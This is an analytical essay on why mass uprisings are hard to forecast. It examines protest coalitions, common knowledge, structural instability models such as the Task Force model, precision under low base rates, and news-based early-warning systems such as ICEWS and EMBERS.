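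Many of the protesters did share a language and a region. In the March survey, 92% of them called Ukrainian their native language, compared with 31% of the revolution's opponents. Half lived in western Ukraine, which had only 18% of the population. After allowing for age, class and other characteristics, Beissinger estimates that a Greek Catholic or Catholic had a 45% chance of taking part. A forecaster could have used these facts to predict fairly well who would join an uprising but not when one would begin, because Ukrainians had spoken the same languages and attended the same churches in 2002, when 6% of them protested.

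Beissinger and two colleagues also found negative coalitions in surveys from Tunisia and Egypt in 2011. Economic motives were more prominent there than language or region, so a forecaster who had learned from Ukraine would have watched the wrong divisions.

### Knowing that others know

A negative coalition can form only if its members find out about each other. In *Elevating Common Knowledge*, Chwe (2015) imagines millions of people who would each join a march if a million others did. They might all march or all stay at home.

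People might all hear about a planned march and still not all join it. I might stay home because I don't know whether you have heard about it, or whether you know that I have. Chwe (2003) argues in *Rational Ritual* that people in this position need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

In 1977 President Anwar Sadat tried to raise the price of bread in Egypt, and major riots followed. A price rise is public, so everyone who is angry about it knows that others have seen it too. The government later made the loaves gradually smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Each customer could notice a smaller loaf but could not tell how many others had noticed.

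Chwe also shows that two groups with identical preferences can behave differently because of who talks to whom. Suppose that A, B, C and D are each willing to protest if at least two of the others do, and that people know only how willing their own contacts are.

In one group, the contacts form a square in which A and C each talk to B and D. A knows that A, B and D are all willing, which is enough people for a protest. But A doesn't know whether C is willing. If C were unwilling, B would know of only one other willing person, A, and would stay at home. A therefore can't rely on B, or on D for the same reason. The others reason in the same way, so nobody protests.

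In the other group, A, B and C all talk to each other, and D talks only to C, so there are still four pairs of contacts. But A knows that B and C know about each other, so the three can rely on each other, and they protest. D, who knows only about C, stays at home. A pollster who asked all eight people about their willingness would get the same answer from each, and counting contacts would not distinguish the groups either.

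The example assumes that people join only if they are certain that enough others will. Real people take chances, so the contrast between real networks is presumably weaker. A more common objection is that nobody thinks through endless layers of "she knows that I know". Chwe replies that people don't have to, because they learn from experience which situations make something known to everyone. For example, someone in a crowded square can see the others and see that the others see them.

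These results make a cascade look less fragile. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, replacing one person was enough to stop a riot. Chwe (1999), in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, tests a similar change in a group of 30. Two people will protest alone, two will join one other person, two will join two others, and so on. If the two instigators change so that each needs one companion, nobody moves first under Granovetter's rule. But if people can tell each other what they are willing to do, two of the four who now need a single companion can agree to start together. Chwe concludes that the extreme sensitivity to the first few people depends heavily on the assumption that communication never goes both ways.

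Communication could therefore make some uprisings more predictable than Granovetter's model suggests, as could the slight randomness that Macy and Evtushenko studied. But communication has this effect only if people tell their contacts honestly how willing they are to protest, and Kuran would expect many of them to lie.

The evidence is mixed on which kinds of contact matter most. A person's close friends tend to know each other, so they easily form common knowledge within a small circle, while acquaintances are more scattered and spread news further. In Chwe's simulations, close ties work better when people need only a few companions, and looser ties when they need many. The sociologist Doug McAdam found that volunteers for the 1964 Freedom Summer, a civil rights campaign in Mississippi, were more likely to take part if they had a close tie to another potential participant, while looser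 ties made no difference. In Ukraine, internet use roughly tripled the odds that a supporter of Yushchenko would also protest, while the strength of people's friendships had no clear effect.

Both findings fit the simulations if most Ukrainians were willing to join only a very large crowd. But internet use is a crude measure of loose ties. Only 10% of Ukrainians in the sample were online, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the survey didn't record.

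Researchers could collect better information about people's friendships. Opp and Christiane Gern asked East German demonstrators whether their friends had taken part, and the answers helped predict who had protested. Chwe suggests also asking whether those friends knew each other. Pollsters could ask a version of that question before an uprising, and it is probably safer to answer than one about the government.

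*Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe 2000) shows that a network helps people coordinate in exactly two ways. Later joiners learn about earlier ones through it, and it creates common knowledge among people who are ready to join at the same stage. The Maidan did both at once, because office workers could see how many activists had come and could also see each other. Network data collected before 22 November would not have included the links that people made by standing in the same square.

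### What data on organisations leave out

Forecasting datasets usually have one row for each country or organisation in each year. A dataset of Ukrainian organisations on 21 November 2004 could have included Pora and Yushchenko's bloc, Our Ukraine, but not the coalition that filled the Maidan the next day, because it had not yet formed.

A dataset with a row for every possible coalition would consist almost entirely of coalitions that never act together. Just 20 organisations can form 1,048,555 coalitions of two or more (2²⁰ − 20 − 1). There are also few successes to learn from. Beissinger counts about 42 revolutions since 1980 that removed a ruler and involved at least 10,000 civilians.

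Even a complete list of coalitions would leave out most of the protesters. Only 21% of the protesters in the March survey belonged to any social or political association, compared with 16% of the whole population and 34% of the people who demonstrated for the government's side. Growth in the number of registered non-governmental organisations could also have misled an analyst about their strength. The number in Ukraine rose from 14,000 in 1996 to more than 40,000 in 2003, but many of them existed only on paper, and the share of Ukrainians who belonged to an organisation rose only from 13% to 16% between 1996 and 2004.

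Data on groups are more useful for estimating how large a movement could become. *Accounting for Numbers*, by Dahl, Gates and colleagues, presents a model in which a movement's demands define its potential audience, and the size of that audience limits how many people it can mobilise. A demand for secession appeals mostly to one minority, while a demand to remove a widely hated ruler can appeal to almost everyone. Money, skills and a large urban population affect how much of the audience a movement can reach.

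The same data can help predict a movement's tactics. Dahl and colleagues find that nonviolent dissent is more likely in urbanised countries that are not democracies, and that ethnic movements are more likely to be nonviolent when the group is larger. Fewer than 10% of the campaigns they examined in independent states switched between violent and nonviolent strategies, so forecasters can usually predict a campaign's later strategy from its initial one.

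But this ceiling does not predict how many people will actually mobilise. Dahl and colleagues acknowledge that this also depends on ideology, leadership and the state's ability to deter people. The ceiling can also change quickly. In Bangladesh, an estimate based on the students' original demand about job quotas would have been far too low.

Agreements between opposition leaders may be the most useful thing forecasters can observe in advance. In the March survey, 46% of protesters said their vote for Yushchenko had depended on endorsements from other politicians, most often Yulia Tymoshenko. Because such endorsements are public and dated, forecasters could record them and identify part of the coalition before the first crowd gathered, though they would still miss people with no loyalty to any politician.

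### Serbia and India in 2026

Serbia's student movement began with anger about a specific failure of government, the November 2024 collapse of a canopy at Novi Sad's railway station, which killed sixteen people. Students blocked universities, bridges and roads, and on 15 March 2025 hundreds of thousands of people filled central Belgrade. The students later decided to contest an election, and on 25 October 2026 their movement won 52.7% of the vote and about 140 of the 250 seats in parliament. President Aleksandar Vučić conceded that night.

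*Anatomy of a Stillborn Revolution* (Ullekh NP and Singh, 2026) describes protests in India that began after an exam paper leaked. Young people gathered in Delhi to demand the education minister's resignation. Their main organisation, the Cockroach Janta Party, took its name from a remark in which the chief justice allegedly compared unemployed young people to cockroaches. Police cracked down on 20 July 2026, but the protesters returned the same night, and the minister eventually resigned. In October, protesters tried to occupy the site again, and police jailed several of them. Over the next month, the organisers could not gather even a hundred people.

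The Indian movement grew after one crackdown and collapsed after another three months later. A forecaster who correctly predicted that the government would use force would still not have known whether the movement would grow or collapse.

Ullekh NP and Singh give three reasons the protests failed. The protesters' demands grew until they included the prime minister's resignation, opposition parties competed for a share of the movement, and welfare spending kept most Indians from joining. The article's summary says the protests "never had a chance". But the article appeared on 20 November, after the protests had faded, and it says that in October social media and even some news outlets had everyone thinking India was in the middle of a revolution.

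Growing demands are a weak explanation for why the movement weakened, because demands also grew in Bangladesh and Serbia, where the movements won. Broader demands can attract new groups, but people who already have what they came for may leave. Welfare spending was a continuous policy, so it can't explain why the movement was strong in July and weak in October, but it may help explain why the protest never spread far beyond the young and educated. Party rivalry is a more plausible cause. Serbia's students kept career politicians off their list of candidates. But politicians led the Orange Revolution, so their presence doesn't always weaken a movement.

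In Journal of Democracy's *Yes, Protest Still Works. Serbia Just Proved It* (2026), Srdja Popovic, a veteran of the movement that brought down Slobodan Milošević, attributes the students' election victory to strategy, organisation and face-to-face campaigning. The students recruited more than 35,000 poll watchers and visited over 400 towns and settlements, including villages where people relied on pro-government television. Forecasters could have observed all of this before election day. But Popovic's account explains how an established movement won an election almost two years after the protests began, and explains little about why a collapsed canopy started them. India's protesters had no comparable opportunity, because the last general election was in 2024 and the next was not due until 2029.

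In ECPS's *To Halt Democratic Backsliding, Protests Must Change the Balance of Power* (2026), an interview from 30 November, Saskia Brechenmacher of the Carnegie Endowment argues more generally that whom a movement mobilises matters more than how many. In her account, protests gain influence by drawing in people who had stayed out of politics, strengthening allies inside institutions, and weakening support for the ruling coalition. This fits both Ukraine and Serbia. Once a protest was under way, a forecaster could check each month whether new kinds of people were joining. This would help to predict the protest's growth but would do little to predict the onset of protests.

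One explanation, Qayyum's *Four factors explain why Gen Z toppled rulers* (2026), was published on 22 July, two days after the Delhi crackdown and before the outcome in India was known. Qayyum compares the uprisings in Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and Nepal, and argues that in each country a leader could have made a small concession but chose to clear the streets instead. India's government tried to clear the streets, then gave up its education minister and survived, which counts in favour of his argument. However, Nepal's government lifted its social media ban within hours of the shootings and still fell. A defender of the argument could say that this concession came too late, but without a rule for what counts as too late, the argument could fit almost any result.

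Qayyum also argues from three rulers who fell. Testing the argument would require a list of governments that faced similar protests, including those that refused to concede and stayed in power. A forecaster would then have to predict which governments would concede, and India's government did so only after its first attempt at force had failed.

Long before the events of 2026, Beissinger predicted that a coalition that assembles within days and agrees only on its opponent is likely to split once that opponent has gone. Yushchenko's coalition in Ukraine split, and the politicians it had defeated later returned to power through elections. After protesters drove out Madagascar's president in 2025, a colonel took over, and an activist admitted a year later that "we had no program, no government ready, no consensus figure". Serbia's students had much longer to organise and choose candidates, so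 if Beissinger is right about the cause, their coalition should hold together better than Ukraine's did.

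## Models built on country characteristics

Because it is so hard to predict which groups will join a protest, many forecasters instead use structural models to find countries that resemble those that became unstable in the past. Kuran accepts that this method can identify vulnerable countries, and several research groups have tested how well it works.

### The Task Force model

The best-known structural model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tested many variables that other scholars had linked to conflict and kept only four.

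| Variable | Measure | Odds of instability |
|---|---|---|
| Regime type | Five categories, from full autocracy to full democracy | 37 times higher in a partial democracy with factionalism than in a full autocracy |
| Infant mortality | Relative to the world average that year | 6.6 times higher for a country at the 75th percentile than for one at the 25th |
| Conflict nearby | Whether at least four neighbouring states have a major armed conflict | 22 times higher if they do |
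| Discrimination | Whether the state discriminates heavily against a minority | 1.9 times higher if it does |

A partial democracy chooses its leader in competitive elections, but either the elections aren't fully fair or people can't take part in politics freely. It has factionalism if rival blocs also treat politics as a winner-take-all contest. Full autocracies, such as North Korea and Saudi Arabia, had the lowest risk, and full democracies were statistically indistinguishable from them. The figure for conflict nearby is very imprecise because it is based on only 11 onsets. Income, inequality, inflation, ethnic diversity and oil exports added nothing significant to the four variables in the model.

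The political scientist James Vreeland objected that factionalism is a circular predictor. Researchers consider low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, when they code factionalism, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of violence and protest to the model. The effect of factionalism barely changed, which suggests that the variable reflects more than existing unrest.

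Goldstone and colleagues built the model to forecast civil wars, genocides and what they call adverse regime changes. To count as a civil war, a conflict had to kill at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year. An adverse regime change was usually a sharp move from democracy towards dictatorship, but the category also included the collapse of a state or the overthrow of one by radical revolutionaries. They did not include mass protest as such, and they deliberately left out peaceful transitions to democracy.

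Their catalogue therefore includes the Iranian revolution and the violent overthrow of Romania's government in 1989, but not the peaceful revolutions of that year in Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The Orange Revolution is also missing, so a warning about Ukraine in 2004 would have counted as a false alarm. These choices were reasonable for forecasting events that policymakers would find undesirable, but they make the model's accuracy weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast a mass uprising.

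### From one case in four to one in fifty

Goldstone and colleagues found 141 episodes of instability in about 7,500 country-years from 1955 to 2003, a rate of 1.9%. Because instability is rare, they borrowed the case-control method from medicine, where researchers compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't.

For each onset, they randomly chose three stable countries from the same region. If an African country became unstable in 1969, for instance, they compared it with three African countries that were stable from at least 1965 to 1971. They used data from 1967 for all four, which gave a lead time of two years. Matching by region and year prevents a model from scoring well merely because Africa has had more conflict than Europe. They had usable data for 117 onsets, which they compared with 351 stable cases.

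The model gives each case a risk score. Goldstone and colleagues set the cutoff for predicting an onset so that the error rate was about the same for onsets and stable cases. At that cutoff, the model correctly classified 80.3% of the onsets and 81.8% of the stable cases.

In this sample, one case in four was an onset. Worldwide, the figure is about one in fifty, which greatly reduces the chance that any given alarm is right. Suppose there are 160 countries, an uprising begins in 2% of them each year, and a model correctly classifies 80% of the countries with uprisings and 80% of those without. In an average year, 3.2 countries will have uprisings, and the model will flag 2.6 of them. It will also wrongly flag 20% of the other 156.8 countries, or 31.4. Of its about 34 alarms, two or three will be right.

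In general, if b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the share of quiet countries that the model wrongly flags,

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

In the example, the share of alarms that are right is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.196), or about 7.5%. For half of the alarms to be right, with recall still at 80%, the model would have to flag only 1.6% of quiet countries instead of 20%.

Goldstone and colleagues' own test produced almost the same precision. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they estimated the weight of each variable from earlier data and ranked every eligible country by risk. They then counted the onsets among the top fifth of cases. The table compares this test with the matched sample, using some counts calculated from their percentages.

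| | Matched sample | All eligible countries, 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Onsets | 117 | 21 |
| Stable cases | 351 | 1,225 |
| Onsets flagged | 94 | 18 |
| Stable cases flagged | 64 | 233 |
| Recall | 80% | 86% |
| Precision | 59% | 7% |

Recall was slightly higher in the worldwide test, but precision was much lower because the test included many more stable countries that could trigger false alarms. The difference was even larger among the cases with the highest scores. In the top tenth, 87% of cases in the matched sample became unstable two years later, compared with 11% (14 of about 125) in the worldwide test.

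The alarms were still useful. Instability followed in 7% of flagged cases but only 0.3% of the others, so a flagged country was more than 20 times as likely to become unstable. An aid agency could use the alarms to decide where to send extra staff, as long as it understood that most flagged countries would remain stable.

The worldwide test was also a little easier than real forecasting. Goldstone and colleagues estimated the weights from earlier years only, but they had chosen the four variables using data that ran to 2003. Only four of the 21 onsets were missing from those data, and the model placed three of them in the top fifth. That is encouraging, but four cases are far too few to establish how well the model forecasts.

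### Why the AUC can still be high

The AUC doesn't depend on how rare uprisings are. In the example with 160 countries, it would be about 0.88 if the risk scores of quiet countries and of countries about to have an uprising followed bell curves of the same width. On average, a country about to have an uprising would then rank above 88% of the quiet countries, but a forecaster would have to flag the other 12%, about 19 countries, before reaching it. If uprisings were ten times as common, half of the alarms would be right with the same AUC.

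Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, used the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how rare events are. It is roughly the average precision, or share of alarms that are correct, as a forecaster lowers the alarm threshold until every event has an alarm. Random guessing scores about the base rate, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

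Their model uses Task Force data from 1976 to 2017, which contain 109 onsets of instability in 5,421 country-years, a base rate of 2.0%. Its three variables are regime type, infant mortality and the number of years since the last instability. It scored 0.108 when predicting onsets one year ahead, about five times better than guessing, but roughly nine in ten of its alarms were false.

Adding more variables did not help. Baillie and colleagues also tried lasso regression, a method that picks useful variables from a long list. It kept 11 variables on average, but chose a different set for each new selection of years. When they tested the one-year models on 2000 to 2015, the lasso models scored 0.038 on average and the three-variable model scored 0.078. This is probably because there are only about a hundred onsets to learn from, so many variables match the pattern of past events by coincidence,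 and a method that searches through all of them will pick some of these.

### A risk without a date

Goldstone and colleagues also varied the lead time. The model was slightly more accurate with data from one year before the onset, and still 75% accurate with data from four years before. It therefore seems to identify countries that remain in danger for years. If it were detecting the approach of a crisis, its accuracy should rise sharply as the onset gets closer.

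Their estimates of how long countries take to become unstable support the same conclusion. Almost half of the countries that enter the top tenth of risk become unstable within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. A constant risk of 11% a year, the rate for the top tenth in the worldwide test, would produce similar figures of 44% after five years and 69% after ten. A government could therefore learn from the model that a country in this group has about a one-in-nine chance of becoming unstable in any given year, but not which year it will happen, as we would expect from Granovetter's argument about street incidents.

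### Structural models of nonviolent uprisings

Chenoweth and Ulfelder applied structural forecasting to the kind of event the Task Force had left out, and built a separate model for each of four theories. In grievance theories, people rebel because they are deprived or badly treated. In modernization theory, economic development, cities and education produce citizens who expect a say in government. In resource mobilization theory, grievances are common, and protest depends on having enough people, money and organisation. In political opportunity theories, people protest when the political system opens up or the government looks vulnerable.

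Each model was scored on data not used to build it, using the AUC and a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes. For an event that happens, the penalty is −ln(p), where p is the forecast probability. A forecast of 50% receives a penalty of 0.7 points, and a forecast of 0.3% receives a penalty of 5.8.

The political opportunity model performed best, and the grievance and resource models had some predictive power. But Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari found that the highest AUC on new data was only about 0.75. At that level, if 157 quiet countries were ranked by predicted risk, an average of about 39 would rank above a country where an uprising was about to begin.

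Chenoweth and Ulfelder then combined the strongest variables from all four models to forecast the uprisings of 2011 and 2012. Their forecasts had mixed results, and they suggested that scholars should emphasise agency, meaning what people decide to do, more than structure. This may be right, but a poor forecast doesn't show what a model is missing. It could be the skill of the organisers, as this conclusion implies, but it could also be hidden preferences, the chance mix of people in a crowd, or a structural condition that nobody has measured well.

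Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari investigated whether the statistical method was to blame. Earlier researchers had mostly used logistic regression, which assumes that each variable raises or lowers the risk in a regular way. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari compared it with seven other algorithms and five ways of averaging the algorithms' forecasts, and tested them all on years after 2008. Some versions used only structural variables, while others also used yearly counts from event data.

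Better algorithms improved the predictions. The most successful kind combines many decision trees, each of which sorts countries by a series of yes-or-no questions. With both structural and event data, these methods raised the AUC for unarmed conflict to 0.83, but every algorithm still predicted unarmed conflict less well than armed conflict. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari conclude that the variables are probably the main problem, because changing the method did not close this gap.

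Campaign length may partly explain why models predict armed conflict better than unarmed campaigns. The data count every year of a campaign, and many civil wars last for years, so a model can predict armed conflict well by identifying countries that are already at war. Unarmed campaigns tend to be shorter, so a model can make fewer correct predictions this way.

A model can keep this advantage even without last year's conflict as an input. Population, ethnic diversity and religious diversity were among the most important variables in the best model, and they change so little that together they almost identify a country. An algorithm can use them to learn that a particular country often has campaigns, and then predict another one there. This might explain the model's forecast of a 97.5% chance of unarmed conflict in Morocco in 2011. Morocco did have an Arab Spring uprising, but slow-moving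 variables and yearly event counts don't seem enough to justify near-certainty about a new one. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari also concede that the event counts may sometimes reflect only a conflict already under way.

Tunisia's forecast of 0.3% shows the opposite weakness. The event counts for 2010 could have included the first two weeks of protests there, but two weeks of unrest make little difference to an annual total. The model produced no forecast for Libya or Yemen because some of their data were missing.

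Finer data could solve some of these problems. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari used yearly data partly because their algorithms already took about twelve hours to run, and monthly data would have required at least ten times as much computing power. A monthly model might have registered the unrest in Tunisia in late December, but by then the uprising had started.

### Causes that change over time

A structural model also assumes that future instability will have the same causes as past instability. In *The Future Is a Moving Target* (2020), Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Task Force model became less accurate after 2004, the year Goldstone and colleagues' own test ended.

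Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings accounted for only part of the decline, even though the uprisings struck several autocracies and the model treats full autocracies as the safest kind of regime. Forecasters could reasonably treat 2011 as a freak year, but a broader decline suggests that the link between a country's institutions and its stability has changed. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the drivers of instability are not constant.

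Some decline in accuracy would be likely even if the causes had stayed the same, since researchers choose variables that fit the data they have. Chance also strongly affects scores when there are only two or three onsets a year. Baillie and colleagues' one-year model scored 0.108 on years from 1975 to 1999 and 0.078 on years from 2000 to 2015. The later score is within the earlier score's margin of error, which ran from 0.04 to 0.18. Baillie and colleagues take the result as a sign that their model still works, but it is equally compatible with a moderate decline.

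The evidence that the base rate has changed is clearer. Goldstone and colleagues counted 35 onsets in the decade from 1965 to 1974 but only 17 in the nine years from 1995 to 2003, although there were more independent countries by then. A model that learns from the earlier decades will tend to predict too many onsets in later ones, even if it still ranks countries correctly by risk. Baillie and colleagues found that their models predicted too many onsets in the higher-risk groups, and they suggest this decline as a possible reason.

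Discarding older data leaves forecasters with even fewer onsets to learn from. Baillie and colleagues found no benefit from training their one-year model on more than about 17 years of data. At the average rate in their dataset, 17 years would contain about 44 onsets. If the causes of instability change within a couple of decades, there may never be enough examples of the current causes to train a model properly.

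Researchers have not updated the Task Force model's measure of discrimination since 2009, according to Baillie and colleagues, so nobody can use the original version for new forecasts.

### Countries with no recent conflict

Fighting often resumes soon after it stops, so a model can score well just by recording where people were recently killed. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) tested how well models do without this advantage by trying to predict the first month in which anyone died in armed conflict and leaving out months in which violence continued.

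Even among these new outbreaks, almost 90% came within two years of earlier violence. Just after fighting stopped, the chance that it would restart the next month was close to 40%. In countries with no deaths for ten years, the chance of an outbreak the next month was about 0.2%. Mueller and Rauh call predicting outbreaks without a recent history of violence the hard problem.

Mueller and Rauh gave one model only three numbers for each country: the months since the last death, since the last month with at least 50 deaths, and since the last month with at least 500. A second model used more than four million articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Economist* and two news services. An algorithm sorted the words in these articles into 30 topics, such as terrorism, trade and religion, without anyone defining the topics beforehand. Mueller and Rauh then measured how much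 of each country's coverage was about each topic.

The forecasts came from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. They covered every month from early 2005 to August 2020, and the model for each forecast was trained only on data from earlier months.

| Information used | AUC, all countries | AUC, no deaths for ten years |
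|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News topics | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The model with three numbers scored very well overall, but it did no better than guessing in countries with ten quiet years. Adding news did not change the overall score, though it provided nearly all of the model's predictive power in the quiet countries. A researcher who looked only at the overall score would have wrongly concluded that the news was useless.

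The news helped partly because newspapers tended to write less about trade, transport and the economy before outbreaks. In the month before violence began in a quiet country, they also wrote almost twice as much about terrorism as in peaceful months. Journalists had presumably noticed that something was wrong in many of these countries, so the model drew on their judgment as well as on statistics.

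Mueller and Rauh tested two sets of structural variables, one based on the Task Force model and the other on the prices of 60 commodities. Both had some predictive power, but less than conflict history alone, and neither consistently improved the model that combined history and news. Structural variables may still help with longer lead times, since a variable like infant mortality was unlikely to predict what would happen the next month.

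An AUC of 0.79 is a strong result for the hard cases, but outbreaks are so rare that most alarms would be false. If the scores followed bell curves and the model erred equally often on cases with and without an outbreak, it would be right about 72% of the time. With a monthly risk of 0.2%, only about one alarm in 200 would then be followed by an outbreak the next month. A forecaster could reduce false alarms by acting only on the highest scores, but would miss more outbreaks.

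Whether so many false alarms matter depends on what it costs to respond to them. Mueller and Rauh imagine that a conflict does $100 billion of damage, and that an intervention costs $1 billion and prevents one conflict in four. Intervening is then worthwhile if

risk × 0.25 × $100 billion > $1 billion

which requires a risk of more than 4%. On their past forecasts, the cheapest policy was to intervene above 4.7%. At that level, violence followed only 16% of alarms across all countries, but intervening still paid off. If interventions prevented only one conflict in twenty, the required risk would rise to 20%.

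The costs are invented, and the average hard case has a risk far below either figure. But the calculation shows that a forecast with low precision can still be useful. An embassy deciding where to review its evacuation plans might accept thirty-four alarms for two or three uprisings, while a government deciding where to send troops might not.

Mueller and Rauh's results apply to mass protest only indirectly, because a large protest counts as an outbreak only if their data record deaths in it as armed conflict. Lesotho had a deep political crisis in 2014, with gunfire in what people described as a coup attempt. The model showed a clear rise in risk, but the warning counts as a false alarm because the data recorded no deaths. Belarus counts as a miss because the model gave no warning before August 2020, when the data record the country's first deaths. Huge crowds protested against a disputed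 presidential election that month.

### High scores in 2026

*A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.95 for a random forest, higher than the scores for unarmed conflict or for new outbreaks in quiet countries. The system combines news-based event data with economic and political indicators from 2000 to 2023. Its most important predictors include population, income per person, quality of government and unstable inflation.

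A score of 0.95 probably doesn't mean that the model can predict new uprisings in quiet countries, which would be a breakthrough. The dataset contains 662 instability events in 5,830 country-years, a rate of 11.4%, which is about six times the rate of onsets in the Task Force data. Either the definition includes much smaller disturbances, or many of the events are continuations of earlier instability. If they are continuations, the score is unremarkable, since Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari reached 0.98 for armed conflict when they counted continuing wars.

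The score also depends on how the researchers divided the data. If they assigned country-years to the training and test sets at random, the model could have been trained on Syria in 2014 and 2016 and then tested on Syria in 2015. Population and income change slowly enough for an algorithm to match a country's data from one year to the next. A forecaster in 2014 would not have had the data for 2016, so only a test on years after those in the training set would show whether the model can forecast.

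The dataset may also count some groups of countries as single countries. It covers 265 countries and territories, but the World Bank, one of its sources, publishes indicators for only 217 economies. The Bank's files also contain about 50 rows for groups of countries, such as sub-Saharan Africa. If the dataset includes some of these groups, they would probably have no recorded events and be easy to classify as stable, which would raise the AUC without improving the forecasts for real countries.

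The system is supposed to identify risks 6 to 12 months in advance. Yearly data can't show whether it does, because an event in early January looks the same as one in December of that year. A forecast made on the previous 31 December would come a few days before the first event and nearly a year before the second.

Researchers could use Mueller and Rauh's approach to check a model built on country characteristics directly. For example, they could train it on data up to 2018 and score it only on later onsets in countries that had been quiet for ten years. When Mueller and Rauh restricted their own test to such countries, the AUC of their best model fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

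## Systems that read news and social media

Infant mortality and regime type barely change from one month to the next, so a structural model based on them can't detect that students have just begun to march. Newspapers and social media can report it within hours. News improved Mueller and Rauh's forecasts most in peaceful countries, but they were forecasting deaths in armed conflict, not protest. American defence and intelligence agencies have paid for larger systems that read such sources continuously, and the records of two of them show how much this helps in forecasting protest.

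### From a news report to an alert

Suppose a newspaper reports that police in the capital arrested twelve students at a march on Tuesday. The system collects the article, identifies its language, finds the names of people and places, and works out which date "Tuesday" means. A coding program then reduces the sentence to a record of who did what to whom, where and when.

The system uses such records to count, for example, the arrests and protests in each country each month. A statistical model trained on earlier months uses the counts, often along with structural variables, to estimate a probability. If the probability is high enough, the system sends an alert.

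Coding mistakes carry through to the forecast. *Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2012) reports that better software raised the precision of one coding program from 50% to over 70%, while the best human coders reach about 80%. Up to three in ten of the program's records were still wrong. A few misread sentences can look like the start of a trend in a quiet country, while in a country with hundreds of protests a month such mistakes add some noise to the count.

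### ICEWS and Egypt

That coding program belonged to the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which the US defence research agency DARPA started in 2007. The first version covered 29 countries in the US Pacific Command's area, including India, China and Madagascar. It forecast five kinds of event up to three months ahead: rebellion, insurgency, ethnic violence, international crisis and domestic crisis.

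*Political Models vs. Current Events* (2011), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, quotes Wired's summary of results that the programme's manager had published in 2010. The models had predicted the right quarter for four of 16 rebellions, political upheavals and incidents of ethnic violence, and the right year for nine. The yearly result is a recall of 56%, which can't be judged without knowing the number of false alarms. The quarterly result is weaker than it looks, because someone who knew the right year for nine events and guessed the quarter at random would get about two right on average, and four or more about one time in six.

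DARPA had asked for much better scores. Parus Analytics, a consultancy, lists the benchmarks as 75% precision and 80% recall for quarterly forecasts. In AFCEA's *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, a manager at Lockheed Martin, which led the project, says that the project met DARPA's requirements. That can be true despite the lower scores, because the two tests counted events differently. The project's record of what happened, Lustick, O'Brien and colleagues' *ICEWS Events of Interest Ground Truth Data Set*, shows whether each kind of event occurred in each country each month. A three-year rebellion therefore counts 36 times, whereas each of the 16 events counted only once, which was probably a harder test.

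ICEWS gave no warning of the Egyptian uprising of January 2011, and Wired criticised the project for this the following month. But Egypt was not one of the 29 countries it covered, and the Pentagon then had no plans to use the system in the Middle East. Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), a blog post by one of the original ICEWS teams, makes this point in the project's defence. This is a fair defence of the models, but it is less reassuring about early warning in general, since somebody has to decide beforehand which countries to watch.

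The early version would probably not have been much use in Cairo either. Its model of domestic crises, the category closest to a mass uprising, relied mainly on how near an election was, how many ethnic groups were excluded from power, how rich and populous the country was, and whether there were crises elsewhere. By contrast, its model of rebellion used counts of hostile statements between the government and the opposition, which can change within weeks.

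By about 2015, the builders had extended ICEWS to 177 countries. It had 100 models and averaged several of them for each kind of event. It drew on about 6,000 news sources and could read English, Spanish, French, Portuguese and Arabic. According to AFCEA, researchers had also begun to study mass protests and hoped to estimate how many would occur in a province three weeks later. Lockheed's favourite example of success was Paraguay, where ICEWS indicated a domestic political crisis three months before parliament removed the president in June 2012. Legislators made that decision, so the example is weak evidence that ICEWS could forecast mass protests.

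Predictive Heuristics reports more informative results for civil wars. The team first tested a conventional model on the 40 civil wars that began between 2000 and 2009. At an alarm threshold of 50%, the model caught two of them and raised no false alarms. At 10%, it caught 15 and raised 245 false alarms. A second model, which used event data, did far better. At the 50% threshold, it got 199 of 286 cases right and raised 33 false alarms.

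The post calls these 286 cases onsets, but it also says that only four civil wars began in the test period, so most of the 286 were presumably months of wars already under way. The model gave none of the four new wars a high probability: about 25% for Senegal the month before its war began, and 10% or less for Nigeria, Libya and Syria, even though the wars in Libya and Syria grew out of the Arab uprisings. The event data made the model much better at tracking existing conflicts but may not have helped it predict new ones.

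### EMBERS

A second system, EMBERS, forecast protests directly. IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, funded it under a programme that ran from April 2012 to April 2015. In *‘Beating the News’ with EMBERS*, Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues describe how it worked in ten Latin American countries: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Mexico, Paraguay, Uruguay and Venezuela. From November 2012 it emailed alerts, eventually about 40 a day, without a person checking them first. It was still running in 2016, when Muthiah, Butler and colleagues reviewed its successes and misses in *EMBERS at 4 years*.

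MITRE, an outside organisation, scored the alerts every month against a list of protests its own analysts had compiled from newspapers. The record is unusually trustworthy because the system's builders could not revise a forecast after the event or choose which protests counted.

Each EMBERS alert gave a date, a city, the group expected to protest, the reason and a probability. An alert from 27 December 2013 gave an 87% chance that an ethnic group would protest in Quito on 4 January over energy and resources. The protest took place on 2 January, and a newspaper reported it on 5 January. EMBERS measured lead time up to the newspaper report, so this alert had a lead time of nine days, although the protest took place only six days after it was sent. Under the same rule, an alert sent after a protest could still count as a success if no newspaper had yet reported the protest.

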